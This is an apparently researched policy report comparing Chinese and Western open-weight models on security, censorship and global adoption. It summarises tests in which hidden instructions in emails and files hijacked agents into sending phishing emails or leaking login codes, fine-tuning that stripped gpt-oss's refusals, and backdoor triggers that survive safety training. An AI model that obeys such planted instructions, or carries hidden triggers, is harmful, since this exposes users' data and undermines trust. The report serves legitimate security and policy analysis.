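Hijacking can harm the person or company an AI agent works for. An attacker can hide instructions, for instance to forward a password, in the emails, web pages and files the agent reads, and the agent may obey them.

In CAISI's 2025 simulations, agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely as American frontier models to follow malicious instructions. Some sent phishing emails, ran malware or gave away login details. Ticong reports that in one test DeepSeek's R1 tried to pass on two-factor login codes 37% of the time, against 4% for the American models. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reports that in another test V3.1 produced phishing emails in 48% of attempts and the leading American model in none. NIST's summary gives no separate figure for gpt-oss,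 so most of the difference could come from the closed models.

GLM-5.2 again did better than DeepSeek. CAISI placed it in a simulated office, hid hostile instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents, and used the most effective of 31 public attacks. None of these attacks hijacked it. CAISI then used an automated system to develop new attacks against each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these longer than the other open-weight models did, but not as long as the American closed ones. This second test covered only one malicious task and one way of delivering it.

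Ubicloud's study is the only one of these to report hijacking results for a current American open-weight model, Nemotron. On published benchmarks, Nemotron and Kimi K2.6 both scored over 99 out of 100, and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 59. But adaptive attacks succeeded in 11 of 12 attempts against Nemotron, nine of 15 against Kimi and five of 12 against DeepSeek, compared with three of 12 against the closed Claude. Twelve attempts each are too few to show that Nemotron is worse than DeepSeek, but the results give no reason to assume that an American open-weight model is harder to hijack.

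In a public competition, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 frontier models, according to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. They succeeded at least once against every model, but much more often against some than others, and the more capable models were not consistently more secure. This suggests that companies should test the particular model they plan to use. They can also reduce the damage from a successful attack by limiting what an agent may do without a person's approval, whichever country its model comes from.

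### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

The tests so far used models as their developers released them. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI also tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with technical expertise, relevant data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. This attacker could retrain the model extensively but couldn't build an equivalent one from scratch.

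The researchers first trained gpt-oss-120b to stop refusing unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without reducing its general ability. They then made one version, which had access to a web browser, as good as they could at biology, and another as good as they could at hacking.

For biology, they compared the retrained model with a version of OpenAI's closed o3 that does not refuse, and with three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

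| Biology test | Retrained gpt-oss against o3 (closed) | Against the Chinese models (open-weight) |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in writing | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding mistakes in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than R1-0528 |
| Long answers about creating biological threats | Worse | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better than all three |

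The retrained model was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in protocols. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average the model did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than R1-0528 with a browser. OpenAI considered o3 to be below its "High" danger level. Because the retrained model had a small lead over the Chinese ones, the researchers thought the release might add slightly to what open-weight models could do in biology.

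Training gpt-oss for hacking achieved little. The specially trained version did slightly better on professional-level challenges, but the gain could have been due to chance, and it still scored below o3. Neither o3 nor any version of gpt-oss could get through any of five simulated networks without hints. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional ones. Most of its failures had little to do with security knowledge. For example, it wasted time on slow commands or abandoned promising approaches too early.

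OpenAI used only o3 for comparison in its cybersecurity tests. The study therefore supports a claim about marginal risk over Chinese open-weight models in biology, but not in cybersecurity. Its cybersecurity results are also out of date as a guide to what retraining could achieve now, because a 2026 model that already works reliably through long tasks might gain much more from specialised training.

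Even in biology, the comparison was uneven because OpenAI retrained its own model for harm but tested the Chinese models without retraining them. It therefore underestimated what an attacker could get out of the Chinese models, which makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it was. The comparison could also err in the other direction, because a real attacker might have more data or better tools than OpenAI's team, or might restore biological texts that OpenAI had filtered out of the training data.

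METR (2025) reviewed the method before the release and made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI says it adopted nine of them. The reviewers worked under a nondisclosure agreement, could propose only changes feasible within 14 working days, and did not assess whether publishing the weights was a good idea. Their main remaining concern was that OpenAI had not published which test results would lead it to classify a model as "High". Outsiders therefore can't tell how close gpt-oss or o3 came to that threshold, only that gpt-oss scored lower than o3.

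The study also left out attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily and publishes the new weights for others to build on. The start-up might mean no harm, but its version could be more dangerous than anything OpenAI had tested.

Despite these gaps, the study counts in OpenAI's favour. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel note in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability within weeks, without comparable evaluations. A worst-case test can stop a developer from publishing a model that is too dangerous, but it does not make a published model harder to misuse. In this case, it showed how completely an attacker could remove the model's refusals.

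### Why trained refusals do not last

Refusal training usually comes near the end of a model's training, after the model has learned what it is supposed to withhold. It changes when the model uses that knowledge but mostly leaves it in the weights. Someone with a copy of the weights can therefore remove the refusals with much less training than it would take to teach the model biology or programming.

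Researchers have tried to make safeguards harder to remove, but O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report in *Deep Ignorance* that further training can consistently undo the existing techniques within several hundred steps. Developers train the models for many thousands of steps. Petropoulos and colleagues say that people have already published hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without its refusals, and that Hugging Face hosts thousands of such altered models.

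A carefully trained Western model loses most of its safety advantage over a carelessly trained Chinese one as soon as somebody shares an altered copy. CAISI makes a similar point about its jailbreak tests. Because they measure only how easily people can misuse a model through prompts, it treats the results for open-weight models as a lower bound on how easily they can be misused.

Closed models have a related weakness when their developers let customers fine-tune them. In *Illusory Safety* (2025), FAR.AI extended its earlier work on harmful fine-tuning to DeepSeek's R1 and the strongest models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google allowed customers to fine-tune, and found all of them vulnerable. But the developer of a closed model, unlike one that has released its weights, can check what customers submit for training, close their accounts or stop offering the service.

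### Filtering the training data

A developer can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. An attacker would then have to teach the model that knowledge, which should take much more work than removing its refusals.

O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. Their stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list associated with dangerous biology, about 8% of the main training data. A gentler version used a second AI model to keep some harmless documents that the list alone would have removed from the final stage of training. The filtered models did poorly on questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself, but the researchers saw no loss of ability on other subjects.

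They then trained the models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models substantially resisted relearning it for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. Training on unrelated, harmless text did not restore the knowledge, although it quickly weakened a competing safeguard. This matters for ordinary deployers, who often fine-tune a model for their own purposes and don't want to make it dangerous by accident.

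The attack took about 17 hours on two processors, which would cost roughly $100 at an assumed rental price of $3 per processor-hour. OpenAI's hypothetical attacker could spend at least $1 million. The two budgets are not directly comparable, because retraining a much larger model costs more, but a model's resistance to a $100 attack doesn't show that filtering would stop a well-funded group.

Filtered models can also still use information that the user supplies, as they did when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer. An additional safeguard helped with this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the relevant text. Someone who already has the right scientific papers might still need help putting them into practice, and multiple-choice questions don't measure how much a filtered model could help with that.

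OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss was less encouraging. The company filtered out some hazardous biological material and roughly halved several other biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with OpenAI's closed o4-mini, whose biology data had not been halved. After they trained both models not to refuse, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict. Halving a dataset apparently leaves enough for a large model to learn the subject. Filtering probably has to be much more thorough to have an effect, which makes it more likely to remove material that doctors and biologists need.

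Later experiments suggest that developers could get stronger protection. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, actively suppressed medical knowledge while training a one-billion-parameter model on filtered data. To match an unfiltered model at predicting medical text, an attacker needed over 20 times as much medical text as with filtering alone. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites experiments in which filtering reduced the unwanted ability more in larger models. Those models had at most 1.8 billion parameters, and it is unknown whether the trend continues at the size of Kimi K3, which has well over a thousand times as many.

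Filtering training data suits biology better than hacking, because dangerous biological facts are fairly specialised, while the skills needed to find and exploit software flaws overlap heavily with those needed to write and repair software. Moonshot removed cyber-related data from Kimi K3.1 Pro, and outside tests of the model will show how far developers can separate hacking skills from ordinary programming skills.

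Even if filtering works, it can't remove knowledge from models that are already public. A person looking for biological help could use an older, unfiltered Chinese model instead of a filtered American one. Filtering would limit how much an early Western release added to the danger, but the public would become safer only if developers everywhere adopted it before their unfiltered models became dangerous.

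### Censorship, hidden behaviour and insecure code

Political censorship is the difference most clearly linked to a developer's country, probably because Chinese regulators expect AI services to respect official positions. CAISI asked the models 190 questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations. DeepSeek's V3.1 repeated misleading claims by the Chinese Communist Party in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, according to Ticong. The American reference models, most of them closed, did so in 2–3%.

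The language of the prompt makes a large difference. In a later test with more questions, CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking's answers agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. The American model in that test, GPT-5, was closed. A company that uses Kimi in English to write software may never notice the censorship, but it would be a serious flaw in a history tutor for Chinese-speaking students.

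Users can at least try to remove the censorship. Perplexity, an American AI search company, retrained R1 in 2025 and published the result as R1-1776, which Wallace and colleagues list among the "uncensored" versions of open-weight models. Outsiders can also retrain a model to strengthen its safeguards. Ticong mentions a version of R1 from Huawei and Zhejiang University that, according to Huawei, blocks nearly all common threats. Retraining takes skill and money and has to be repeated for each new model, so a model without the censorship is still more convenient.

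Hidden behaviour is much harder to find. A developer, or someone who tampered with the training data, could make a model behave normally until a particular phrase appears and then, for example, insert a security hole into a program. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* explains that someone who has the weights still cannot prove that no such trigger exists, and that deliberately implanted behaviour can survive later safety training. The investment firm does not accuse any Chinese developer of this, but considers the risk unacceptable in defence, intelligence and critical infrastructure.

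Western weights are just as hard to inspect as Chinese ones. A buyer may reasonably trust an American developer more because the buyer can question its staff or sue it, but trust in the supplier is not evidence that the model is safe. The supply chain can also cross borders. Sequoia says Thinking Machines trained Inkling partly on text generated by Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model. Inkling could have acquired some of Kimi's behaviors, but training on that text alone does not suggest that Inkling has a hidden trigger.

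The comparisons of refusals, hijacking and censorship do not measure how often models accidentally write insecure code, so they give a company no reason to review code written by a Western model less carefully than code written by a Chinese one.

### Who would be safer after an earlier Western release

A hospital or software company that wants to run its own model would probably get less political censorship from a good, recent Western open-weight release. If the developer were as careful as OpenAI was with gpt-oss, it would probably also get stronger refusals and better documentation of the risks. The gain depends on what the organisation would otherwise use. It could be large for a company replacing DeepSeek V4 Pro, but small or even negative for one replacing GLM-5.2 with a model like Mistral Large 2, which had the weakest refusals in Cisco's tests.

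Many deployers can already get better protection by using a closed American model through its developer's servers. An earlier open release would mainly help those that need to keep their data in-house, retrain the model or avoid depending on one supplier. Those deployers can put their own filters around any open-weight model, which may improve safety more than switching to a model from another country.

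Refusals can also deter some casual misuse. A teenager who tries a harmful request on a hosting company's chatbot may give up when the model refuses, even though an altered copy is available elsewhere. Hosting companies would probably prevent some harm by replacing a model that almost always complies with simple jailbreaks with one that usually refuses.

A safer Western alternative would hardly affect determined misusers. They can keep using the Chinese models they have, or take the Western one and remove its refusals. They care about what a model can do and what it costs to run. If the Western model is better at hacking or biology than anything already open, publishing it earlier makes the public less safe, even if the released version reliably refuses harmful requests.

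A Western developer could still release an open-weight model that helps ordinary deployers without giving determined misusers much help, if the model were no more capable than existing open-weight models in dangerous domains. To establish that, the developer would have to retrain both its own model and rival models for harmful uses. OpenAI did not retrain rival models in 2025.

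## The shift to Chinese base models

After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, many Chinese companies built their first language models on Meta's Llama, according to *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025), a Stanford policy brief by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues. Developers now more often build on Chinese models. A base model is a published model that others train further to make derivatives. In February 2026, about 70% of the new derivatives of major language models on Hugging Face had a Chinese base model.

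Nobody can count every use of an open-weight model, because anyone can run a private copy. The evidence comes from Hugging Face's records, services that pass requests to many models, and companies' own statements. Chinese models overtook American ones in new derivatives at the start of 2025 and in downloads that summer. On OpenRouter, the best-documented of these services, Chinese models have led every week since the spring of 2026.

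### Downloads

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) counts downloads of about 1,500 language models released since ChatGPT. European models led at first because of the French company Mistral, and American ones took over with Llama 3 in 2024. By March 2025, people had downloaded American models 177 million times, Chinese ones 97 million times and European ones 65 million times. The Chinese total passed the American one in late July 2025. By March 2026 it had reached 1.15 billion, against 723 million for American models and 163 million for European ones.

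Downloads of American models thus quadrupled in a year, while downloads of Chinese models grew twelvefold. The totals are approximate. The three regional figures add up to 2.04 billion, but elsewhere Lambert and Brand put the downloads of the models they track at over 3 billion.

Alibaba's Qwen family, which passed Llama in September 2025, accounts for 942 million of the Chinese downloads. Without Qwen, Chinese models would have only about 210 million, far fewer than American ones. Moonshot and Z.ai, which publish some of the strongest open-weight models, have had quite limited adoption by this measure, according to Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models*. The Chinese lead in downloads therefore comes mainly from one company and is weak evidence of how many people use near-frontier weights.

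Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, used Hugging Face's internal logs and covered all kinds of models, including image and speech models. They counted at most one download per user per day and ignored downloads of models more than a year old, because outdated software keeps fetching old models that hardly anyone uses. Hugging Face (2026) published a figure for the Chinese share in March, and daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race* gives the American share for the same period.

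| Source | Period | Chinese models | American models | Chinese share of the two countries' total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | August 2024 – August 2025 | 17.1% | 15.8% | 52% |
| Hugging Face and daily.dev | February 2025 – February 2026 | 41% | 36.5% | 53% |
| Lambert and Brand (calculated from their totals) | March 2025 – March 2026 | 62% | 32% | 66% |

The Chinese share ranges from 17% to 62% largely because researchers count other publishers differently. Longpre and colleagues attribute 58% of downloads to unaffiliated users and international online groups, some of which repackage companies' models so they run on ordinary computers. Lambert and Brand track only the main models from known developers. China leads the United States in all three counts, but only narrowly in two. The change from earlier years is much larger than these narrow leads, since American developers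 had over 60% of downloads before late 2022.

The counts also differ on which Chinese company leads. In Longpre and colleagues' data, DeepSeek had 9.6% of recent downloads and Qwen 4.6%, but Lambert and Brand put Qwen far ahead. One likely reason is that Lambert and Brand count every request for a model's files. Automated testing systems may fetch the same small model many times a day, and Qwen has many popular small models. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models had 32.9 million downloads, about as many as all models from Z.ai, MiniMax, Mistral, Moonshot, Nvidia and OpenAI combined.

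Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters make up about three-quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand track, so comparing models of similar size gives a more balanced picture. The table shows the most downloaded Chinese and American model in each size class on 23 May 2026.

| Parameters | Chinese model | Downloads | American model | Downloads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 billion or less | Qwen3-0.6B | 108m | Gemma 3 1B | 37m |
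| 1–5 billion | Qwen3-VL-2B | 207m | Llama 3.2 1B | 69m |
| 7–9 billion | Qwen2.5-7B | 134m | Llama 3.1 8B | 152m |
| 10–50 billion | Qwen2.5-14B | 38m | gpt-oss-20b | 68m |
| 50–100 billion | Qwen3-Next-80B | 15m | Llama 3.1 70B | 22m |
| 100–250 billion | Qwen3-235B | 4m | gpt-oss-120b | 38m |
| Over 250 billion | DeepSeek R1 | 25m | Llama 3.1 405B | 21m |

American models lead in four of the seven classes. Some of the Llama models have had longer to accumulate downloads, but OpenAI published the gpt-oss models only in August 2025.

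To allow for both size and age, Lambert and Brand divide a model's downloads by the tenth-highest number that models of similar size had reached at the same age. They call the result the Relative Adoption Metric:

RAM(m, t) = D(m, t) / C₁₀(b, t)

Here D is the number of downloads of model m after t days, and C₁₀ is the tenth-highest download count in the model's size class b. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 20 after 180 days. Z.ai's GLM-5 also scored 20 after 30 days but fell to 7 after 90, while DeepSeek V3.2 stayed below 1 throughout. An American open-weight release can therefore still attract unusually many users, even though Chinese models lead in total downloads.

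Alibaba claims that its Qwen models were downloaded more than 3 billion times in the six months to August 2026 (Rai, 2026, *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*). Hugging Face counted 418 million downloads for Google and 227 million for Meta in 2026. Lambert and Brand recorded 154 million Qwen downloads in February, a pace that would produce about 920 million in six months. Either Qwen's monthly downloads more than tripled after February or Alibaba counted more broadly, so its figure is a poor basis for comparison with Google and Meta.

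### Derivatives

Derivatives are better evidence than downloads that people are building on a model, because someone had to adapt the base model and publish the result. According to Lambert and Brand, the share of new derivatives based on Chinese models rose from 10% in November 2023 to 70% in February 2026. Meinhardt and colleagues put the share at 63% in September 2025. The European share fell from 58% in January 2024 to 4% in February 2026, which leaves 26% for American models.

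In a CAISI chart reproduced by Meinhardt and colleagues, uploads based on Chinese models outnumber those based on American ones from about February 2025. Qwen again accounts for most of the change. Its share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, while Meta's fell from a peak of 44% in August 2024 to 11%.

The number of Qwen derivatives depends on the counting method. In March 2026, Hugging Face counted more than 113,000, or over 200,000 including every model tagged Qwen. Its August report, as quoted by Constellation Research, put the number at 151,448, with 180 to 210 new ones a day. Google had 82,506, and the report's 2.6-to-1 ratio of Qwen to Meta derivatives implies about 58,000 for Meta. Google and Meta together therefore still have nearly as many derivatives as Qwen, partly because the totals include models published when Llama was the usual choice.

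Lambert and Brand's count excludes derivatives with five or fewer downloads and copies that were only converted to run on a laptop. Even so, a burst of Qwen derivatives in June 2024 was mostly spam. The count also relies on uploaders to name the base model, and it treats a student's experiment the same as a commercial product. It misses companies that fine-tune Qwen and keep the result private, and developers who train on a Chinese model's outputs without using its weights, as Thinking Machines did with text from Kimi K2.5.

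### Tokens on OpenRouter

OpenRouter gives customers access to hundreds of open-weight and closed models through one interface. Its logs show how much people use each model, which Hugging Face cannot measure. *State of AI* (2025), by Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues at OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, analyses over 100 trillion tokens from these logs.

Chinese open-weight models' share of weekly tokens rose from as little as 1.2% in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025. Their share averaged 13.0% over the year to November 2025, compared with 13.7% for open-weight models from elsewhere and 70% for closed models from outside China.

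The shift was faster among open-weight models alone. Lambert and Brand found that Chinese developers took a large lead in the summer of 2025, and that their share of tokens rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in the 14 months to January 2026. The data cover only the ten most used open-weight models each month, so they may understate the share of developers whose users are spread over many models.

Chinese models then overtook American ones across all of OpenRouter, including closed models. OpenRouter processed 210 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November 2026, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). The six Chinese models in the top nine processed 111 trillion of them (53%), and the three American models processed 19 trillion (9%). Chinese models would still have led even if every model outside the top nine had been American. It was the 30th week in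 a row that Chinese models led, so the run began in the week ending 3 May.

These weekly figures are not fully comparable with the 2025 series because they cover all Chinese models, including those whose weights are not public. They also depend heavily on one company, DeepSeek, whose V4.1-Flash-1017 model alone processed 65 trillion tokens, almost a third of the platform's total.

A year earlier, the whole platform had processed 7 trillion tokens a week, and the top nine had included one Chinese model. The three American models in the November 2026 list together process more than twice that total. Most of the Chinese volume must therefore be new work, with only a small part moved from American models.

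OpenRouter's customers are not typical of all AI users. More than half of its usage comes from outside the United States, and its figures exclude developers' own interfaces, cloud platforms, consumer apps and private servers. Longpre and colleagues did not use OpenRouter data because it covers a limited selection of models and users and is skewed towards models without an API elsewhere. Aubakirova and colleagues consider the platform representative, but they acknowledge that its data exclude small models that people run themselves.

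Asplund reports in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* that Chinese open-weight models grew to more than half of OpenRouter's usage between March and July 2026, while the company's revenue per token fell by about 60%. OpenRouter probably attracts customers who care about price, because it makes it easy to compare models and switch between them. Free offers also distort the figures; Dataconomy reports that those in programming tools raised the token volume of MiniMax's M2.5.

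The models rank differently by spending. Writing software is the largest category of spending on OpenRouter. Claude Opus 5.5 received 22% of the money in that category and Kimi K3.1 Pro came second with 10.1%, according to *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus* (陈, 2026), a report for a Chinese state news site. Customers seem to give cheap Chinese models large volumes of work and pay more for American models on tasks they consider important.

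Tokens are also a poor measure of the number of users. Aubakirova and colleagues found that the average request contained about 6,000 input tokens and 400 output tokens, and that programming requests often exceeded 20,000 input tokens. An agent that rereads the same code at every step can use more tokens in an afternoon than a person chatting in months. If one large customer moves its agents to a cheaper model, a country's share of tokens can change noticeably even though hardly anyone has switched.

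### Products built on Chinese models

Companies seldom have to disclose which base model they use, and the known cases are too few to give a market share or a crossover date. They do confirm that Western companies build products on Chinese weights:

- **Perplexity** built its uncensored R1-1776 on DeepSeek's R1.
- **TNG Technology Consulting**, a German company, made its Chimera models by merging the weights of several DeepSeek models. On OpenRouter, TNG's models processed 1.13 trillion tokens in the year to November 2025, more than Moonshot's.
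- **Airbnb** relies heavily on Qwen for its customer-service agent, its chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025. The agent also uses models from other developers.

Aubakirova and colleagues classify a model by where its developer is based, so TNG's tokens should count as non-Chinese although the weights came from DeepSeek. A country's share can therefore mislead, because the figures for Western open-weight models include some models built from Chinese weights.

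According to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the August report, American developers built most of their 2026 releases above 100 billion parameters on Chinese models. Exceptions include original American models such as Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra.

Hugging Face says that more than 30% of the 500 largest American companies have verified accounts on its site, but an account does not show which models a company uses. Governments are also building on Chinese models. The Decoder reports that Singapore's national AI programme relies on Qwen.

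Downloads, derivatives and tokens are imperfect measures in different ways, but all three have moved strongly towards Chinese models, so a counting error is unlikely to explain the shift. Worldwide, Chinese models are now the most common starting point for new public derivatives, mainly because of Qwen. The evidence about Western companies is much weaker. The counts cover the whole world, and Hugging Face finds that people tend to use models from their own region, so some of the shift could come from growing use in Asia. The counts also don't show why developers chose Chinese models, or whether they would have chosen differently if Western companies had published more.

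### Use and dependence

A company that builds on Qwen does not necessarily depend on Alibaba. Once it has saved the weights, it can keep running and retraining them even if Alibaba deletes the files or stops publishing new ones. Alibaba's licences have also become more generous. It restricted two sizes of Qwen2.5 to research in 2024, but released Qwen3 in 2025 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use and modification. Alibaba cannot revoke that licence for users who keep to its terms, so stricter terms for a later model would not affect copies of Qwen3.

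The company may still want Alibaba's next model, because older models soon fall behind. If Alibaba stopped publishing, the company could switch to another developer's weights. It could reuse its data and tests, but it would have to repeat the fine-tuning and check the new model's behaviour. For a customer-service agent, this might take weeks. A national programme that has adapted a model to several local languages would have more to redo.

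Past changes suggest that many users switch easily. Counting only the ten most used models, Meta's share of open-weight tokens on OpenRouter fell from 37% in January 2025 to zero by August. On Hugging Face, interest in a new model usually peaks almost at once and lasts about six weeks on average. However, the users of these two platforms are the ones who find switching easiest. A company that has built a model into its products may stay with it for years, and neither source would show this.

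Customers who use a Chinese model on its developer's own servers depend on that developer much more than customers who only use the weights. The developer can raise the price, change the model or close the account, just as an American company can with a closed model. If the weights are public, the customer can at least move to another host and keep the same model. Token counts by model do not show who hosted the model, so they cannot separate customers who depend on DeepSeek from those who only use its weights.

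## Whether delay hands the open ecosystem to others

Chinese developers now supply most of the base models that others build on, and many American commentators blame Western companies and governments for keeping the best Western models closed. If they are right, a release lag costs a company or its country much more than some goodwill among users. The argument has three premises:

1. A release lag leaves Western open-weight models weaker than Chinese ones.
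2. People who build on open weights choose the strongest model they can get.
3. Their choice gives the model's developer, or its country, lasting commercial, technical or political influence.

If any of these is false, a Western developer can wait without giving much away.

### Who makes the argument

R Street Institute's *Model Panic* claims that users go elsewhere whenever the United States makes its own models harder to reach or less reliable. Its main example is the Commerce Department's order of June 2026, which took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline for 18 days. Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 the day after the order. The institute says developers in Jakarta, São Paulo or Nairobi will use what is available rather than wait for Washington to settle its access policies. But the order interrupted access to closed models. It shows why a customer might want weights that nobody can switch off,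 but it doesn't show that a company loses users by publishing its weights a few months late.

In *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Ben Brooks sees OpenAI and Meta converging on an unspoken rule of publishing weights behind the frontier while keeping frontier models closed. Brooks worries mainly about "digital feudalism", in which everyone rents capable AI from a handful of companies. That would be a problem even if China published nothing. Brooks concedes that frontier models are so expensive that perhaps only companies with other lucrative businesses will give them away, and possibly only for a time.

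The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 described open models as strategically valuable for innovation, academic research and global adoption, according to State of AI's *Open Models Are Now Geopolitics*. State of AI adds that each installation can draw developers, tools and infrastructure towards the company or country whose model became the default. In *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, a Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) analysis, Lauryn Williams (2026) warns that America's bet on frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative.

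Several other versions of this argument are about regulation. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) objects to domestic rules that penalise open weights, and Hsu, writing for the Hudson Institute, objects to broad restrictions that push developers towards Chinese models and hardware. Both kinds of regulation are much stronger measures than a company voluntarily waiting three months.

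In an Interconnects essay published in July 2026, just after the launch of Kimi K3, Nathan Lambert opposed bans on open weights and called their spread good for society. But Lambert also called it "an incredibly safe equilibrium" for the best models to be available only in closed form for several months before similar open ones appear. On this view, a short lag is a useful buffer, and the mistake would be to fall behind in open models altogether.

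Many of the people in this debate have money at stake. On the day Meta released a new open-weight model in August 2026, Mark Zuckerberg asked Washington in an essay to support American open-source AI (Fortune, *Meta brandishes open source AI models again*, 2026). Patience (2026), in *Meta Reopens Its Models*, considers Meta's openness a way to reach hardware it does not control. Reflection AI, a start-up that calls itself America's open frontier lab, raised $2 billion on much the same argument as Zuckerberg's. Closed developers have the opposite interest, because strong open models cut into their profit margins. Lambert observes that developers have an incentive to exaggerate the capabilities of their own models and the risks of their competitors' models.

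### Trading protection for leadership

In the two-date model from earlier, a frontier developer publishes its weights after L months and rivals publish an equal model after R months. If L is shorter than R, the lag protects for L months, and the developer's model is then the best open-weight model for the remaining R − L months. Each extra month of protection therefore shortens the developer's lead by a month.

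If R is five months, a two-month lag gives two months of protection and three months of leadership. A six-month lag gives five months of protection and no leadership, since the model is already second-best when its weights come out. A developer that cares about both should therefore never choose a lag slightly longer than R.

Many developers do not start at the frontier. If a company launches its closed model d months after the first closed model of that strength and waits another L months to publish the weights, it can lead the open field for only R − d − L months, where R is the number of months rivals need to publish comparable weights after that first model. If rivals need five months, a company three months behind has two months to divide between protection and leadership. A company five or more months behind cannot lead even by publishing on launch day, so waiting does not reduce its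 time in the lead.

The premise that delay makes a developer's open models weaker than its rivals' is true only of developers that are close to the frontier and wait too long. Anyone testing it against actual releases has to separate models that a company held back from models that were already weaker when they were finished.

### The record of Western releases

Six releases range from no lag to about a year.

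| Model | Weights published | Release lag | Position among open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 23 July 2024 | None | Strongest |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | 5 August 2025 | Just under 4 months | Close to the best Chinese models |
| Grok 2.5 (xAI) | 23 August 2025 | About a year | Well behind |
| Muse Spark Open (Meta) | 15 October 2026 | 71 days | Behind GLM-5.3 |
| Large 4 (Mistral) | Late October 2026 | About 3 weeks | Behind GLM-5.3 |
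| Ergo (Amazon) | 1 December 2026 | None | Behind Kimi K3.1 Pro on most tests |

Meta went from leading the open field to trailing it. After Llama 3.1, it published two Llama 4 models in April 2025, again without a lag, and kept training a much larger one, Behemoth, whose release it then postponed. Brooks notes that Meta had once called open source a way to "control our own destiny" but now cited "novel safety concerns" as a reason to withhold its most capable models. However, press reports in May 2025 said engineers were struggling to improve Behemoth enough to justify a release. *Life After Llama* adds that critics accused Meta of letting benchmark answers into Llama 4's training data. Meta had not offered Behemoth to customers in closed form either. The episode is therefore better evidence that Meta had fallen behind than that caution had lost it users.

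Muse Spark better fits the argument that delay cedes the open ecosystem to others. Meta launched it on 8 April 2026 (*Introducing Muse Spark*) and kept the weights private. In Meta's own tests, it came first on a set of hard health questions with 42.8%, followed by GPT-5.4 with 40.1%, and led by about a point on a test of web research. If Meta had published the weights that day, the best open model on at least these tasks would probably have been American. Keeping them private worried developers who had built projects on Llama. By July, Lambert ranked an updated version, Muse Spark 1.1, below both Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, so the opportunity had lasted about three months at most.

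Meta launched Muse Spark 1.2 as a closed model on 5 August 2026 and promised on 10 August to release its weights. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reported that the weights would follow within a few weeks, but they took more than nine weeks. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), written by Meta staff, explains that Meta had given the model more safety training to make it harder to misuse when run without the protections on Meta's servers.

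Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) claims American leadership in its title. By then Meta had already launched a newer model, Muse Spark 1.3, on 2 September. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, reported that the company would not say whether it would release that model's weights. Meta is also keeping a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, closed. Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, says that Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, cited security and performance as the reasons for generally not opening the most advanced technology. Meta has published no performance figures for Muse Wonder, so outsiders can't tell whether it would outperform other open models if released.

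OpenAI published gpt-oss two days before it launched GPT-5, whose weights it did not release. Brooks says the company approved the release of gpt-oss partly because the model was behind the closed frontier. State of AI puts gpt-oss's reasoning close to that of o4-mini, a closed model from April 2025. Pressure from rivals seems to have prompted the release. Lin and Wu note in *OpenAI delays open-weight model as Chinese rivals close in* that OpenAI committed publicly to open weights only after DeepSeek emerged. Gpt-oss found many users even though it trailed GPT-5.

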